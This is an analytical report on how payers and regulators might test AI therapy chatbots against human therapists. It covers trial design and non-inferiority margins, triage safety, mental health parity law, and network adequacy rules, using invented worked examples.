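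Better models seem to conduct better sessions. Limbic, the British company whose tools Kaiser was evaluating, assigned 227 adults to one text session with a language model, the same model with Limbic's own system added, or one of six licensed therapists, according to Emora Health's *AI outperformed therapists*. Clinicians rated the sessions without knowing who had conducted them. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) reports that Limbic's agents scored above the therapists. This result is a good reason to run a trial that measures patients' recovery, but it can't replace one, because a single typed session suits software and a skilled session doesn't guarantee that the patient gets better. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a separate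 study in which a chatbot struggled to apply specific techniques consistently.

Palmer, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health*, tested an anxiety program in which AI delivers material written by clinicians. Patients did about as well as people who had face-to-face therapy, and clinicians spent an average of 1.6 hours on each patient. But the researchers took the face-to-face group from outside the study instead of assigning patients at random, and several of the researchers work for ieso, the company behind the program.

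The strongest evidence concerns blended care, in which patients still see a therapist. Riper, Kleiboer and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Blended Treatment for Major Depression*, randomly assigned 835 patients in nine European countries to usual care, mostly face-to-face therapy, or to a mix of therapist sessions and online modules. The blended treatment was no worse at any point, and it was slightly better at three and six months. Fewer than 5% of patients in either group got markedly worse. The trial ran from 2015 to 2017, so it involved no generative AI, and patients in the blended group still had between 3 and 12 sessions in person, depending on the country. Total costs weren't significantly lower with blended treatment.

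The evidence for generative AI in a supporting role is promising but less rigorous. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* compared 150 NHS patients in group therapy who used an AI tool between sessions with 94 who used ordinary workbooks. The AI group attended more sessions and dropped out less often, but the study did not randomize patients, so more motivated patients may have chosen the tool.

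Human support may matter less than this suggests. *Efficacy of AI-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy interventions for anxiety and depressive symptoms*, a review of 16 studies, found no clear difference between programs with and without it. Only five of the studies included human support, and the review says it is too early for firm conclusions.

### How large a trial has to be

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new treatment or the established one and decide in advance how much worse the new one may be. That allowance is the margin. The new treatment passes if the whole 95% confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, stays on the right side of it. If the two treatments are in fact equally good, the number of patients needed is:

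patients per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ margin²

The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly passing a treatment that is worse by the full margin to 2.5%. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of passing a treatment that is truly equal. The margin is in SDs, so a margin of 0.2 requires 15.68 ÷ 0.04, or 392 patients per group. For a 90% chance, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the total for both groups is about 1,052, the number Riper and colleagues calculated. They recruited fewer patients, but blended care still passed because it did slightly better than usual care.

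A wider margin makes the trial much cheaper, so a vendor has reason to choose one. The last column of this table shows how many fewer patients would recover if 2,400 therapy patients in the invented plan switched to software that was worse by the full margin, assuming that half of all therapy patients recover.

| Margin | Patients per group | Per group, if a quarter drop out | Fewer recoveries among 2,400 patients |
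|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 392 | 523 | 190 |
| 0.3 SD | 175 | 234 | 283 |
| 0.5 SD | 63 | 84 | 460 |

A trial with a 0.5 margin could therefore call software "non-inferior" even if nearly one patient in five missed out on a recovery. Riper and colleagues chose 0.2 because earlier research had put the smallest difference that matters to patients at 0.24. The Swedish trial's margin of 0.30 is above that, so the trial could have succeeded despite a loss that matters to patients.

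The margin also has to be small compared with the benefit of therapy. If therapy improves on no care by 0.6 SD, a margin of 0.3 SD lets a replacement pass with only half the benefit. The pooled effect of generative AI on depression was 0.21. If the established treatment were only that effective, a product that did almost nothing could pass with a margin of 0.2.

Averages can conceal a loss too. Suppose nine patients in ten do 0.1 SD better with software, while the most severely ill tenth do a full SD worse. The average loss is only 0.01 SD, so the product easily passes a non-inferiority test. Losses can also accumulate if a payer compares each cheaper version with the previous version rather than with a clinician. Three successive "non-inferior" replacements could then leave patients 0.6 SD worse off.

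Careless research can also favor the vendor in a non-inferiority trial. When patients ignore their assigned treatment or get the other one as well, the two groups tend to look alike, which makes it easier to conclude that the product is no worse. The same carelessness hurts the vendor in a trial designed to show that the product is better. An auditor should therefore ask for results among patients who actually received each treatment, as well as among everyone assigned to it.

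The trial would be large, but a payer could run it. The invented plan has 8,000 members in therapy, so a trial with 523 in each group would need about 13% of them, and half of those would receive therapy that the plan already pays for. If the software were truly slightly worse than the therapists, by 0.1 SD, the trial would need 1,568 patients per group. A payer unwilling to run a trial that size should probably keep the therapists.

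### What the payer's own data should contain

Trials leave out many of the patients a payer has to cover. The Swedish trial excluded people with a significant suicide risk or severe depression, and Riper and colleagues excluded those with psychosis, bipolar disorder or substance dependence. The Kaiser member who reported the maximum symptoms in an e-visit could not have joined the Swedish trial. A payer therefore needs results for its own patients, and a regulator should ask for at least the following, with the same figures for patients who saw clinicians.

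| Subject | What to record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Symptom scores at the start and at fixed dates, by severity band; the share who got worse | Good averages that come from mild cases |
| Dropout | Everyone offered the service, including those who never opened it | Success rates that count only people who stayed |
| Crisis handling | Each alert, how long a person took to respond, and any emergency visit or suicide attempt afterwards | Alerts that nobody read |
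| Time to a human | Days from asking for a clinician to a live conversation with one | Software that delays care |
| Patients outside trial criteria | Separate results for people at risk of suicide, and those with severe depression, psychosis or addiction | Use of the product on people nobody tested it on |

Dropout can make a service look more effective than it is. If 1,000 members receive the service, 400 finish it and 200 of those recover, the payer can report a 50% recovery rate, although only 20% of the members it moved to software recovered. Uneven dropout also makes comparisons between services unreliable. *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, a pilot trial in Hong Kong, randomized 124 people equally between the two services. All 62 people in the chatbot group completed the questionnaires, but only 41 of the 62 in the hotline group did.

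A before-and-after improvement isn't enough evidence either. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 users of a Slingshot AI chatbot and reported a 0.93 SD fall in depression symptoms within ten weeks, but it had no comparison group. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway, as people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial did. A payer can create a comparison group by introducing the service in randomly chosen regions first.

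The result can also depend on the questionnaire. *Putting equity first* cites a trial of a chatbot for new mothers that found a small improvement on the PHQ-9 but none on a questionnaire designed for postnatal depression. The payer should name its main measure before it sees the results.

Crisis logs are especially valuable because published research doesn't show how often chatbots fail. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August review of 119 papers on how mental health chatbots might hurt people. The review listed 22 types of harm and concluded that the frequency of the main failures, such as invented facts and excessive agreement with the user, was unknown. Crises will occur even among patients who seem safe. The Swedish researchers had screened out people at significant risk of suicide, but 11 participants still reported suicidal thoughts at the end.

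Vendors also replace their models often, and the Swedish trial changed models partway through. A regulator can't demand a new two-year trial for each update, but it can require the payer to keep reporting these figures, broken down by model version.

### Triage is a separate task

A chatbot that treats mild depression well may still be poor at recognizing who needs urgent help. The right measure for triage is missed emergencies, meaning people the system sent to an app or a routine appointment when they needed urgent care.

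Overall accuracy is nearly useless for comparing an AI service with the clinicians it replaces, because it can hide missed emergencies. Suppose 10,000 people ask for help and 200 of them have emergencies. If clinicians miss 10 emergencies and software misses 30, and both handle everyone else correctly, their accuracy is 99.9% and 99.7%, even though the software missed three times as many. Software that never recognized an emergency would still be 98% accurate. An auditor should count both missed emergencies and false alarms, since a system that sent everyone to the emergency room would miss no one.

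Emergencies are rare, so a small test includes too few of them to measure how often software misses one. Even if software catches all of the first 50 emergencies, its true miss rate could still be about 6%. At the rate above, finding those 50 would take 2,500 patients. The union's four runs of Kaiser's e-visit are therefore too few to establish how often it misses an emergency.

In a proper test, a clinician would interview a random sample of patients soon after the software assessed them, without seeing its recommendations. The payer would check for emergency visits, hospital admissions, suicide attempts and deaths among all patients over the next month, including those sent to self-help apps. Complaints alone aren't enough to find missed patients. In the Kaiser file, the patient whom the telephone script failed to identify was discovered because a therapist happened to write a report.

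There is little research on this task. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a review from July 2026, reports substantial gaps in language models' consistency and safety when psychiatric tasks run over several exchanges. It supports using them to help with documentation, but not to make high-stakes decisions unsupervised. It also reports encouraging results for AI-assisted clinical interviews, so a conversational system might well do better than a fixed questionnaire, and might even do better than a clinician who is tired after many calls. A payer that believes this can test it fairly cheaply, because one interview per patient is enough.

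### Which alternative is the right one

Much of this standard looks unreasonable if, as Hong and Emanuel argue, the patient's alternative is no care. For someone who would never have reached a therapist, a waiting list is the right comparison, and insisting on a trial against therapists could withhold a helpful product for years. That delay would harm patients while saving the payer money.

The objection to using "no care" as the baseline is that some payers create the waiting list. If a regulator accepts that baseline, a plan with a worse network gets an easier test for its chatbot. A plan with a six-month wait could meet its obligation with software that a plan with a two-week wait could not use.

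A regulator can respect both arguments by letting a plan offer the chatbot to everyone based on a waiting-list trial, but not counting it as the therapy the plan must provide until it has passed a comparison with clinicians. Members then lose nothing while the research continues, and the payer still has to find them a therapist.

The right comparison is hardest to choose in a county with no clinicians, where the payer didn't cause the shortage and can't end it alone. There, the AI service should be compared with the care a diligent payer could have arranged, such as video therapy at the going rate with a therapist elsewhere in the state. If the therapist's earliest appointment were eight weeks away, the service would only have to be better than waiting for those eight weeks, and after that it would be compared with the therapist. The payer should have to prove that it was diligent, since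 it has the records of which clinicians it approached, what it offered them and why they refused.

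## Testing an AI service under the parity law

An auditor testing an AI service under the parity law compares the limits the plan puts on mental health care with the limits it puts on medical care. The quality of the service matters only if the plan relies on it to justify a limit, so whether the service is as good as a therapist does not by itself determine whether the plan complies. The auditor can therefore run most of the test from plan documents and claims, without waiting for a clinical trial.

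The test in force comes from a 2013 federal rule. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory explains in *DOL Signals Continued MHPAEA Enforcement Amid Rulemaking Reset* that the reasoning behind a limit on mental health benefits must be "comparable to, and applied no more stringently than" the reasoning behind limits on medical benefits. This standard covers both the plan's written terms and how the plan operates.

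### The four steps

The 2013 rule divides benefits into six classes: inpatient care in and out of network, outpatient care in and out of network, emergency care, and prescription drugs. Weekly sessions with a contracted therapist are in-network outpatient care, so the plan must compare them with other benefits in that class, such as physical therapy and cardiac rehabilitation. The test should classify the therapy that members have trouble getting, not the chatbot. Even if a vendor is right that its chatbot is a wellness extra, a rule that members must use it first is still a limit on therapy.

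An employer might try to avoid the test by putting the chatbot in its employee assistance program, which typically offers staff a few free counseling sessions and usually falls outside the parity law. But under federal rules, the program loses that exemption if members have to use up its benefits before the health plan will pay.

**Naming the limitation.** Craig (2026), of the insurance broker Baldwin, lists step therapy as a nonquantitative treatment limitation (NQTL). Step therapy means that a patient must try a cheaper treatment before the plan pays for a more expensive one. An AI-first requirement closely fits that description. A limitation need not be a written rule. AGG argues that a vendor's process for steering or reviewing claims can be part of an NQTL, so a booking page that pushes members toward software could count too. The Labor Department has already objected to one automated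 screen, alleging that Kaiser improperly used patients' answers to questionnaires to keep them from care (Mondaq, *Kaiser Settles DOL Behavioral Health Parity Suit for $32 Million*).

The plan must state the factors behind the limit, define each one, and say where its figures come from. A factor is a reason for applying the limit to one benefit and not another, such as high cost or a shortage of clinicians. A plan might define "high cost" as more than $1,000 for a course of treatment, based on last year's claims. Saving money is a legitimate factor under the parity law, as long as the plan applies it to medical care as well.

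**Comparing the benefits.** An investigator checks whether the plan's written terms set the same limit on every outpatient medical benefit that meets the plan's thresholds. The investigator also checks how often the plan grants exceptions in practice, how long members wait and who reviews their requests. Unequal results don't prove a violation under the 2013 rule, but they show where to look.

Both comparisons matter for Kaiser's e-visits. Kaiser could argue that it treats depression no differently because it also uses e-visits for physical complaints such as acne. But it is applying the same process differently if a clinician reviews the acne questionnaire before the patient gets an answer and nobody reviews the depression questionnaire.

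A member who sues needs evidence of how the plan limits medical benefits to compare with its limits on mental health care, and the plan holds that evidence. In *T.E. v. Anthem*, a federal appeals decision from January 2026, the member alleged that Anthem was stricter with mental health claims but pointed to no evidence of how it had limited medical benefits in practice, according to a law firm's summary on BenefitsLink.

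### What the plan must put in writing

Since 2021, an amendment to the parity law has required plans to prepare a comparative analysis of each NQTL. The statute lists five things the analysis must contain.

| The analysis must contain | For an AI-first requirement, this means |
|---|---|
| The plan's terms and every benefit they apply to | The exact wording, and a list of all outpatient benefits with the same requirement |
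| The factors behind the limit | Why the plan chose therapy, and why it left out other benefits |
| A definition of each factor, and the evidence used | Cost thresholds, waiting times, clinical trials and vendor data |
| A comparison with medical benefits, as written and in operation | Exception rates and days until a member sees a clinician, for both kinds of care |
| Findings, including any that point to a violation | A conclusion that the plan reached before a regulator asked for it |

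Regulators and members of ERISA plans can demand the analysis. If a regulator finds a violation, the plan has 45 days to propose corrections. If the regulator's final decision is that the plan still doesn't comply, the plan must notify all its members within seven days.

Plans have done these analyses badly. NFP's *Departments Release 2025 MHPAEA Report to Congress* (2026) reports that none were sufficient when plans first submitted them. Crowell & Moring's *Tri-Agencies Release Fourth Mental Health Parity Report to Congress* (2026) reports that at CMS this was usually because they gave too little detail about the factors, the standards and how the plan applied them.

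An AI service makes the parity analysis harder because the vendor may hold the information the employer needs. If the chatbot refers a member to a therapist only above a certain symptom score, the employer needs to know that score and the reason for it. The employer can't finish the analysis if the vendor treats the score as a trade secret. Employers should require disclosure in the contract, before the service starts.

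### AI first for therapy only

Suppose the invented plan makes members use a chatbot for four weeks before it pays for a therapist. It has no similar requirement for physical therapy, so a member with a bad knee can see a physical therapist right away. The plan gives two factors for the requirement: a course of treatment costs more than $1,000, and members wait more than 14 days for a clinician.

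Ten sessions of psychotherapy cost $1,100 and the wait is 30 days, so psychotherapy meets both thresholds. Physical therapy also meets them, since 12 sessions at $95 cost $1,140 and the wait is 18 days. The plan fails the test because it doesn't apply the same requirement to physical therapy, and no one has to evaluate the chatbot to show this.

The 2013 rule includes a very similar example, in which an employer requires members to use up the counseling sessions in its assistance program before its health plan will cover mental health treatment, but has no comparable requirement for medical care. The rule prohibits this. Those counseling sessions were with people, so replacing them with software would hardly strengthen the plan's case.

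A plan could still defend an AI-first requirement by pointing to its step therapy rules for medical conditions. Requiring members to try a generic drug before an expensive one isn't a valid comparison, because prescription drugs are a separate class. A better comparison is a rule that patients with back pain must try physical therapy before the plan pays for a scan, because outpatient scans and psychotherapy are in the same class. But such a rule covers one complaint, usually follows clinical guidelines and sends the patient to a licensed professional, while the AI-first requirement sends everyone who wants therapy to software. The plan would need evidence of similar strength, and the trials so far don't show that generative AI matches a therapist.

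The plan's best argument for offering a chatbot is probably the shortage of therapists. That is a real reason, but the plan must respond to this shortage as it does to others. If it raises fees or pays for out-of-network visits when dermatologists are scarce, it can't offer only a chatbot when therapists are scarce. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Trump administration narrows mental health parity enforcement focus* reports that the Labor Department treats a similar disparity as a warning sign, where a plan helps patients who can't find an in-network medical provider but gives no comparable help with behavioral care.

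### AI first for therapy and physical therapy

If the plan extends the requirement to physical therapy, members must first spend four weeks with an app that guides their exercises and checks their movements through the phone's camera. Members lose a month of human care in both cases, and the plan may well comply with the parity law.

The parity law sets no minimum standard of care. *MHPAEA Compliance*, a broker's guide from PPI Benefits, says plans don't have to cover all mental health treatment but can't apply their rules more stringently to it than to medical care. A plan may therefore comply by making its medical care worse to match its mental health care.

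The law still gives members some protection. An insurer that requires patients to try software before seeing a therapist must require the same of patients with bad knees before they see a surgeon, and those patients and surgeons will complain. Many payers would probably drop the idea.

Extending the requirement to one medical benefit may not be enough, however. An investigator should apply the plan's factors to the whole class. These figures are invented:

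| In-network outpatient benefit | Cost of a course | Wait | Meets both thresholds? | AI first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy | $1,100 | 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| Physical therapy | $1,140 | 18 days | Yes | Yes |
| Cardiac rehabilitation | $3,600 | 20 days | Yes | No |
| Nutrition counseling for diabetes | $500 | 10 days | No | No |
| Dermatology | $300 | 35 days | No | No |

Cardiac rehabilitation meets both thresholds but has no AI-first requirement. The plan might justify this by saying that unsupervised exercise is dangerous after a heart attack. That is sensible, but it makes risk of harm a third factor, which the plan must then apply to psychotherapy too. It would have to explain why a month without a clinician is too risky for heart patients but acceptable for patients who may be suicidal.

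The evidence must also be comparable. If the plan waited for a randomized trial against physical therapists before it adopted the exercise app, it can't rely on a vendor's before-and-after figures to adopt the chatbot.

The requirement could also affect very different shares of the two kinds of care. For example, psychotherapy might make up 85% of the plan's outpatient mental health spending, while physical therapy makes up 8% of its outpatient medical spending. Regulators proposed in 2023 that a plan could apply an NQTL to mental health benefits only if the NQTL also applied to at least two-thirds of the medical benefits in the same class. At 8%, the requirement would have failed that test. Regulators dropped the test from the final rule in 2024, so the imbalance is a reason to investigate but not a violation in itself.

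Lastly, the investigator should look at exceptions. Suppose that, for each benefit, 1,000 members ask to skip the software. The plan approves 600 of the physical therapy requests, because it accepts a doctor's note, but only 200 of the psychotherapy requests, because it relies on the chatbot's own assessment. The written requirement is the same, but the plan violates the parity law by applying it more stringently to psychotherapy.

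A plan that complies with the parity law could still break other rules. Colorado's ban on paying for AI psychotherapy, for example, has no exception for insurers that apply the same policy to physical therapy.

### Free software beside a $30 visit

The parity law has a separate, numerical test for copayments, deductibles and the other charges that PPI Benefits' *MHPAEA NQTL Comparative Analysis* lists as financial requirements. Under the 2013 rule, a plan may charge a copayment for therapy only if copayments apply to at least two-thirds of medical benefits in the same class, measured by what the plan expects to pay. The therapy copayment can be no higher than the predominant level, which is the one that applies to more than half of the medical benefits with a copayment.

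Suppose the invented plan expects to pay $20 million for medical office visits, which the rule lets it treat as a separate group. Copayments apply to $17 million of that, or 85%, so the plan can charge a copayment for therapy. Of the $17 million, $10 million has a $30 copayment and $7 million has a $50 one. The $30 copayment applies to 59% of the $17 million, so $30 is the most the plan can charge for a therapy session. It can't charge $50 by arguing that therapists are specialists, because the rule doesn't let plans test specialists separately. If copayments had applied to only 60% of medical visits, the plan could not charge one for therapy at all.

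A free chatbot changes none of these numbers, and the parity law lets a plan charge nothing for a mental health service instead of $30. The plan could even raise copayments to $60 for both therapy and medical visits and still pass. The increase would mostly steer members seeking therapy, because only they would have a free substitute.

The plan would fail if it raised only the therapy copayment, to $50, in the year that the chatbot arrived. A conditional discount is harder to judge. If the plan waives the $30 copayment for members who complete the chatbot program first, it is using price to enforce something like an AI-first requirement. But members who decline the program pay only what the law already allows the plan to charge, so the plan probably has the better argument. An auditor who suspects that the plan is using price to steer members to the chatbot should check the booking page and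 the referral rules, where the NQTL test applies.

### The 2024 rule and its suspension

A 2024 rule would have made AI substitution easier to challenge. Under the proposed version, plans would collect data on how their NQTLs affect access to care (Federal Register, 2023). The final version added several duties.

Under the "meaningful benefits" duty, a plan that covers a mental health condition has to cover a core treatment for it in every benefit class where it covers medical care. A core treatment is one that is standard under independent clinical standards. A plan that covered only a chatbot for depression would have had trouble meeting this duty, because guidelines recommend psychotherapy and antidepressants. A requirement to try an AI service first would have been harder to catch, because it delays the core treatment but doesn't end coverage for it.

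The rule also required plans to collect outcome data and to take reasonable action if the data showed a material difference in access between mental health and medical care. In the example with both benefits, suppose 70% of members seeking physical therapy see a clinician within six weeks, but only 40% of those seeking psychotherapy do. Under the 2013 rule, an investigator must find out why. Under the 2024 rule, the gap would have been a strong sign of a violation, and the plan would have had to act on it.

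Plans could not use biased factors either. A plan with a ghost network might have cited low past use of therapy as evidence that members didn't want therapists. An investigator could have objected that use was low because the plan's directory was wrong.

Alston & Bird (2024), a law firm, told employers that their comparative analyses would have to meet six new content requirements from January 1, 2026. The ERISA Industry Committee, which represents large employers, sued in January 2025, arguing that regulators had exceeded their authority and given plans too little time. On May 15, 2025, the three departments responsible announced that they would not enforce the new parts of the rule until 18 months after a final decision in the lawsuit (Department of Labor, *Statement of U.S. Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services*, 2025), so few plans have probably had to meet the new requirements.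 The 2013 rule and the 2021 statute still apply.

The departments said they would not enforce the suspended duties, which include meaningful benefits, data collection and a certification by the plan's fiduciary, but they have not repealed the rule. IMA's *MHPAEA* (2025) therefore overstates the change when it lists these duties as "no longer required". A member's lawyer could still cite the rule, though a court may give little weight to a rule the government won't defend. Husch Blackwell's *MHPAEA July 2025 Update* (2025) warns that states may also take a different approach to insured plans, although the federal health department encouraged them to follow its example.

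On March 30, 2026, the departments told the court that they would replace the rule instead of defending it. Bloomberg Law's *Agencies Plan Mental Health Parity Proposal by End of Year* (2026) reports that they promised a proposed rule by December 31, 2026. Craig wrongly describes this as a promise of a final rule. The proposal had not appeared by mid-October, so an auditor should check the Federal Register for it before relying on any summary of the law. The last proposal took about 13 months to become final. At that pace, a rule proposed at the end of 2026 would become final early in 2028, and most plans would not have to follow it until 2029, though they will be choosing AI services in the meantime.

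### The September 2026 bulletin

For now, the best guide to federal enforcement is Field Assistance Bulletin 2026-03, which the Employee Benefits Security Administration (EBSA) issued to its staff on September 8. EBSA is the Labor Department agency that oversees employer plans. The bulletin gives members no rights they can enforce, and EBSA can revise it at any time. *Mental health parity enforcement is live* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the bulletin, which names three priorities.

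The agency's first priority is exclusions and other limits that apply only to mental health care. If a plan covers a mental health condition, it generally can't refuse outright to cover a treatment for that condition while paying for similar medical treatments. A plan that covered physical therapists and chatbot therapy but never human therapists would be an obvious target.

EBSA will also concentrate on medical necessity standards and reviews, including prior authorization. Plans may use their own clinical guidelines if these are no stricter for mental health than for medical care, and must give them to members who ask. If software decides who is ill enough to see a therapist, its scoring rule closely resembles such a guideline, so a member should ask for it.

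The remaining priority is network adequacy, particularly how plans admit and pay clinicians. It matters here because a payer may present its AI service as a remedy for a shortage of in-network clinicians that its own low fees have caused.

EBSA published a list of red flags on the same day. The ones Becker's Behavioral Health describes don't mention AI services, but several would apply to them.

| Red flag | What it could look like with an AI service |
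|---|---|
| Prior authorization for nearly all mental health benefits but few medical ones | Every therapy request starts with a chatbot assessment |
| Extra review steps for mental health | Members must submit the chatbot's symptom scores to see a therapist |
| Visit limits with no medical equivalent | The plan pays for six human sessions, then only for software |
| Telehealth for medical care but not for behavioral care | Members get video visits with doctors, but only a chatbot for depression |
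| Help finding a medical provider but not a therapist | Staff find the member a cardiologist, or send a link to the chatbot |

Software that approves therapy faster helps members, so automation alone is not a sign of a parity violation. EBSA objects when a plan automates prior authorization for medical care but handles mental health requests by hand, and it has had plans extend their automated systems to mental health.

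Rosanes reports lawyers' advice that a red flag is a warning, not a finding, and that documenting a response to one doesn't protect a plan from a lawsuit. Another EBSA memorandum from 2026 may matter as much. According to AGG, it directs investigators toward conflicts of interest and conduct that enriches administrators. A company that administers a health plan, owns the chatbot vendor and writes the rule sending members to the chatbot would fit that description well.

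### Objections from employers and insurers

Employers say they support parity but can't tell what complies. Bettelheim reports that they find the standards too subjective and technical, and quotes the Business Group on Health, an employers' organization, on "significant gaps in the guidance". The record partly supports them. If no plan submits a sufficient analysis on the first attempt, some plans are careless, but the instructions are probably unclear too. The Labor Department's own inspector general recommended more guidance on NQTLs (Department of Labor OIG, 2025).

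Plans struggle to explain limits they inherited years ago from an administrator, but that is a weak excuse for failing to explain an AI-first requirement. A plan that introduces a chatbot next January will have chosen it recently, for reasons it can write down.

Employers also object that regulators hold them responsible for disparities they can't control, such as those caused by a shortage of psychiatrists. That is a fair criticism of judging plans by outcomes alone. The 2024 rule partly addressed it by requiring reasonable action instead of equal results. A plan still controls what it offers members during a shortage.

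The legal dispute is mainly about how far regulators can look at results. The employers who sued argued that the 2024 rule went beyond the statute, and Cohen (2026), in *Parity and… Building a Better Behavioral Health System*, published by the insurers' Association for Behavioral Health and Wellness, wants the next rule to stay within it. But Congress told plans to compare limits "in operation", and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without data on what happened to members. The statute doesn't specify which data to use or how large a difference matters. A narrower rule could specify both while still requiring the data.

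The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association warned that the 2024 rule could increase care that clinicians don't recommend. Insurers will probably make a similar argument for AI, that a chatbot spares people with mild symptoms unnecessary therapy. But Bettelheim cites a 2023 analysis in *Health Affairs*, which found that some managed care companies had used internal guidelines that contradicted professional standards. The parity law doesn't require a regulator to decide how much therapy people need. An insurer may restrict unnecessary therapy if it restricts unnecessary physical therapy and scans just as strictly.

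The American Psychiatric Association (2025) and other organizations urged the three departments in December 2025 to strengthen enforcement, and the association has criticized the decision to rewrite the rule.

Insurers' most consequential request may be for safe harbors, which would protect plans that meet set standards. Cohen's examples include expanding the provider network and reaching performance benchmarks. Such safe harbors could encourage useful investment and would give employers the certainty they ask for. But if the next rule doesn't define a provider as a licensed person, a plan could expand its network by buying a chatbot. It could also meet a benchmark for waiting times if an instant conversation with software counts as an appointment.

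## Checking whether an AI service can be counted as a network

A plan can count a chatbot toward its network only if the rules let the plan treat it as a provider. The federal rules on network adequacy don't mention AI. They exclude software in places, but more or less by accident, through wording CMS wrote to deal with billing numbers or doctors who see patients by video.

### How regulators measure a network

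CHBRP (2024), a program that analyzes insurance bills for California's legislature, lists three numerical measures of network adequacy: how far members must travel to a provider, how many providers the plan has per member, and how long members wait for an appointment. Regulators sometimes also rely on attestation, in which the plan itself declares that its network is adequate.

**Travel time and distance.** For Medicare Advantage, CMS sorts counties into five types by population and density and sets travel limits for each specialty. In the version of the rule on FindLaw, the limit for a psychiatrist is 20 minutes and 10 miles in the largest urban counties, 75 minutes and 60 miles in rural ones, and 110 minutes and 100 miles where fewer than 10 people live per square mile. A plan passes if at least 90% of Medicare beneficiaries in urban counties, or 85% elsewhere, live within the limit of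 a psychiatrist in its network. One psychiatrist can satisfy this test for a whole town, even with no open appointments.

**Providers per member.** Medicare Advantage plans in urban counties need 0.14 psychiatrists per 1,000 people:

minimum number of psychiatrists = 0.14 × people to cover ÷ 1,000, rounded up

Each plan must have enough clinicians for the number of people a very large plan would enroll in that county, whatever its own size. If 200,000 beneficiaries live there and a plan at the 95th percentile enrolls 10% of them, the figure is 20,000 and every plan needs three psychiatrists. Three psychiatrists who each see members one afternoon a week would meet that requirement. California is more careful. *Counseling Non-Physician Mental Health Professional Ratio Standards and Methodology*, from the state's Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC), sets a ratio for therapists who aren't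 physicians and distinguishes clinicians who belong to one plan's network from those who belong to several.

**Waiting time.** Insurers on the federal Marketplace must hire an outside company to phone a random sample of their clinicians, posing as new patients. Under CMS's *Appointment Wait Time Secret Shopper Survey Technical Guidance* (2024), callers count the business days until the first available appointment, and the insurer passes if at least 90% of the clinicians surveyed offer one within the time limit. Callers replace clinicians they can't reach, which inflates the score. In CMS's example, they try to reach 125 mental health clinicians, set aside 35 as unreachable or no longer in the network, and find timely appointments with 85 of the other 90. The insurer scores 94.4%, although only 68% of the 125 offered a timely appointment.

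**Attestation.** Medicare Advantage plans attest that their networks are adequate for any provider type that CMS chooses not to check in a given year. Plans entering a new county once needed only an attestation too. According to CMS's *Medicare Advantage and Section 1876 Cost Plan Network Adequacy Guidance* (2022), they have had to demonstrate an adequate network since the 2024 contract year, and CMS can turn them down. Attestation would be the easiest route for a payer that wanted to pass off software as a provider, because the regulator never sees a list of providers.

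### The standards in force, and what has loosened

The table gives the standards for outpatient mental health care.

| Program | Travel | Providers per member | Wait for a routine appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 10 to 100 miles to a psychiatrist, depending on the county | 0.12 to 0.14 psychiatrists per 1,000 people | 30 business days |
| Medicaid managed care | Each state chooses at least one numerical standard, which may be distance | Each state chooses | 10 business days, from 2028 |
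| Federal Marketplace | Limits by county type, for 90% of enrollees | No federal ratio | 10 business days |
| California (state-regulated plans) | State limits in miles or minutes | Ratios by county type, including for non-physician therapists | 10 business days for a therapist, 15 for a psychiatrist |

California's rules are strict partly because the 10-day limit also covers follow-up visits for most patients in therapy. A plan that offers a prompt first session and then only an app for two months would break that limit.

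eCFR's *Network adequacy standards* gives the timetable for the Medicaid limits. The waiting limit applies to contract years starting on or after July 9, 2027, and the independent phone surveys that test it start a year later. Mercer's *CMS Medicaid Managed Care Final Rule* translates those dates into January to July 2028 and January to July 2029, depending on the state. Plans will therefore owe members a 10-day wait for a year before their state has to check by phone that they provide it.

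Medicare Advantage's network rules have largely stayed the same. A summary on JD Supra reports that CMS declined in 2025 to expand network standards for mental health care, though it acknowledged concern about access. KFF's *Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program Enhance Some Consumer Protections* notes that CMS also dropped a proposal for 2027 to make it easier for members to change plans when their provider leaves the network.

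Network rules have loosened most on the Marketplaces. Under CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2027 Final Rule* (2026), states that run their own Marketplaces no longer need travel standards at least as strict as the federal ones and must only ensure a "sufficient choice of providers". States that use the federal Marketplace can apply to review networks themselves, and CMS will accept their decisions. CMS's *2027 Final Letter to Issuers in the Federally-facilitated Exchanges* (2026) keeps the federal travel limits where CMS still reviews networks, and the waiting-time limits everywhere on the federal Marketplace.

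The same rule allows plans with no network on state Marketplaces from 2027 and on the federal one from 2028. Such a plan sets a price for each service and must show that enough providers will accept it as full payment. A software vendor would accept a price that most therapists refuse, so if vendors counted as providers, a very low price could look adequate. CMS has promised more guidance on how these plans can prove access. Epstein Becker Green's *Non-Network Plans May Be on the ACA Exchanges* (2026) reports that several cities and a physicians' group sued on June 3 to block the rule, including its provisions on non-network plans.

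Self-funded employer plans have no numerical standards to loosen, since regulators judge their networks mainly under the parity law.

### An always-available service against each measure

If a regulator measured the distance from members to the place where they receive care, a chatbot on their phones would be zero miles away, and the plan would count as reaching 100% of its members in every county, including counties with no clinicians. The Medicare Advantage rule instead compares members' homes with providers' locations, so a plan would have to give the chatbot an address. The vendor could get around this by renting an office in the county.

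Provider ratios become meaningless if software counts as a provider. Suppose the invented plan has 50 therapists for its 100,000 members, or one for every 2,000, and a chatbot that can hold 1,000 conversations at once. If the plan counted each conversation as a provider, it would report one provider for every 95 members, and it could improve that ratio further by renting more computing power. Counting the chatbot as a single provider would change the ratio very little. A regulator couldn't use the arithmetic to choose between these methods, because provider ratios are meaningful only when each provider has a roughly human number of working hours in the week.

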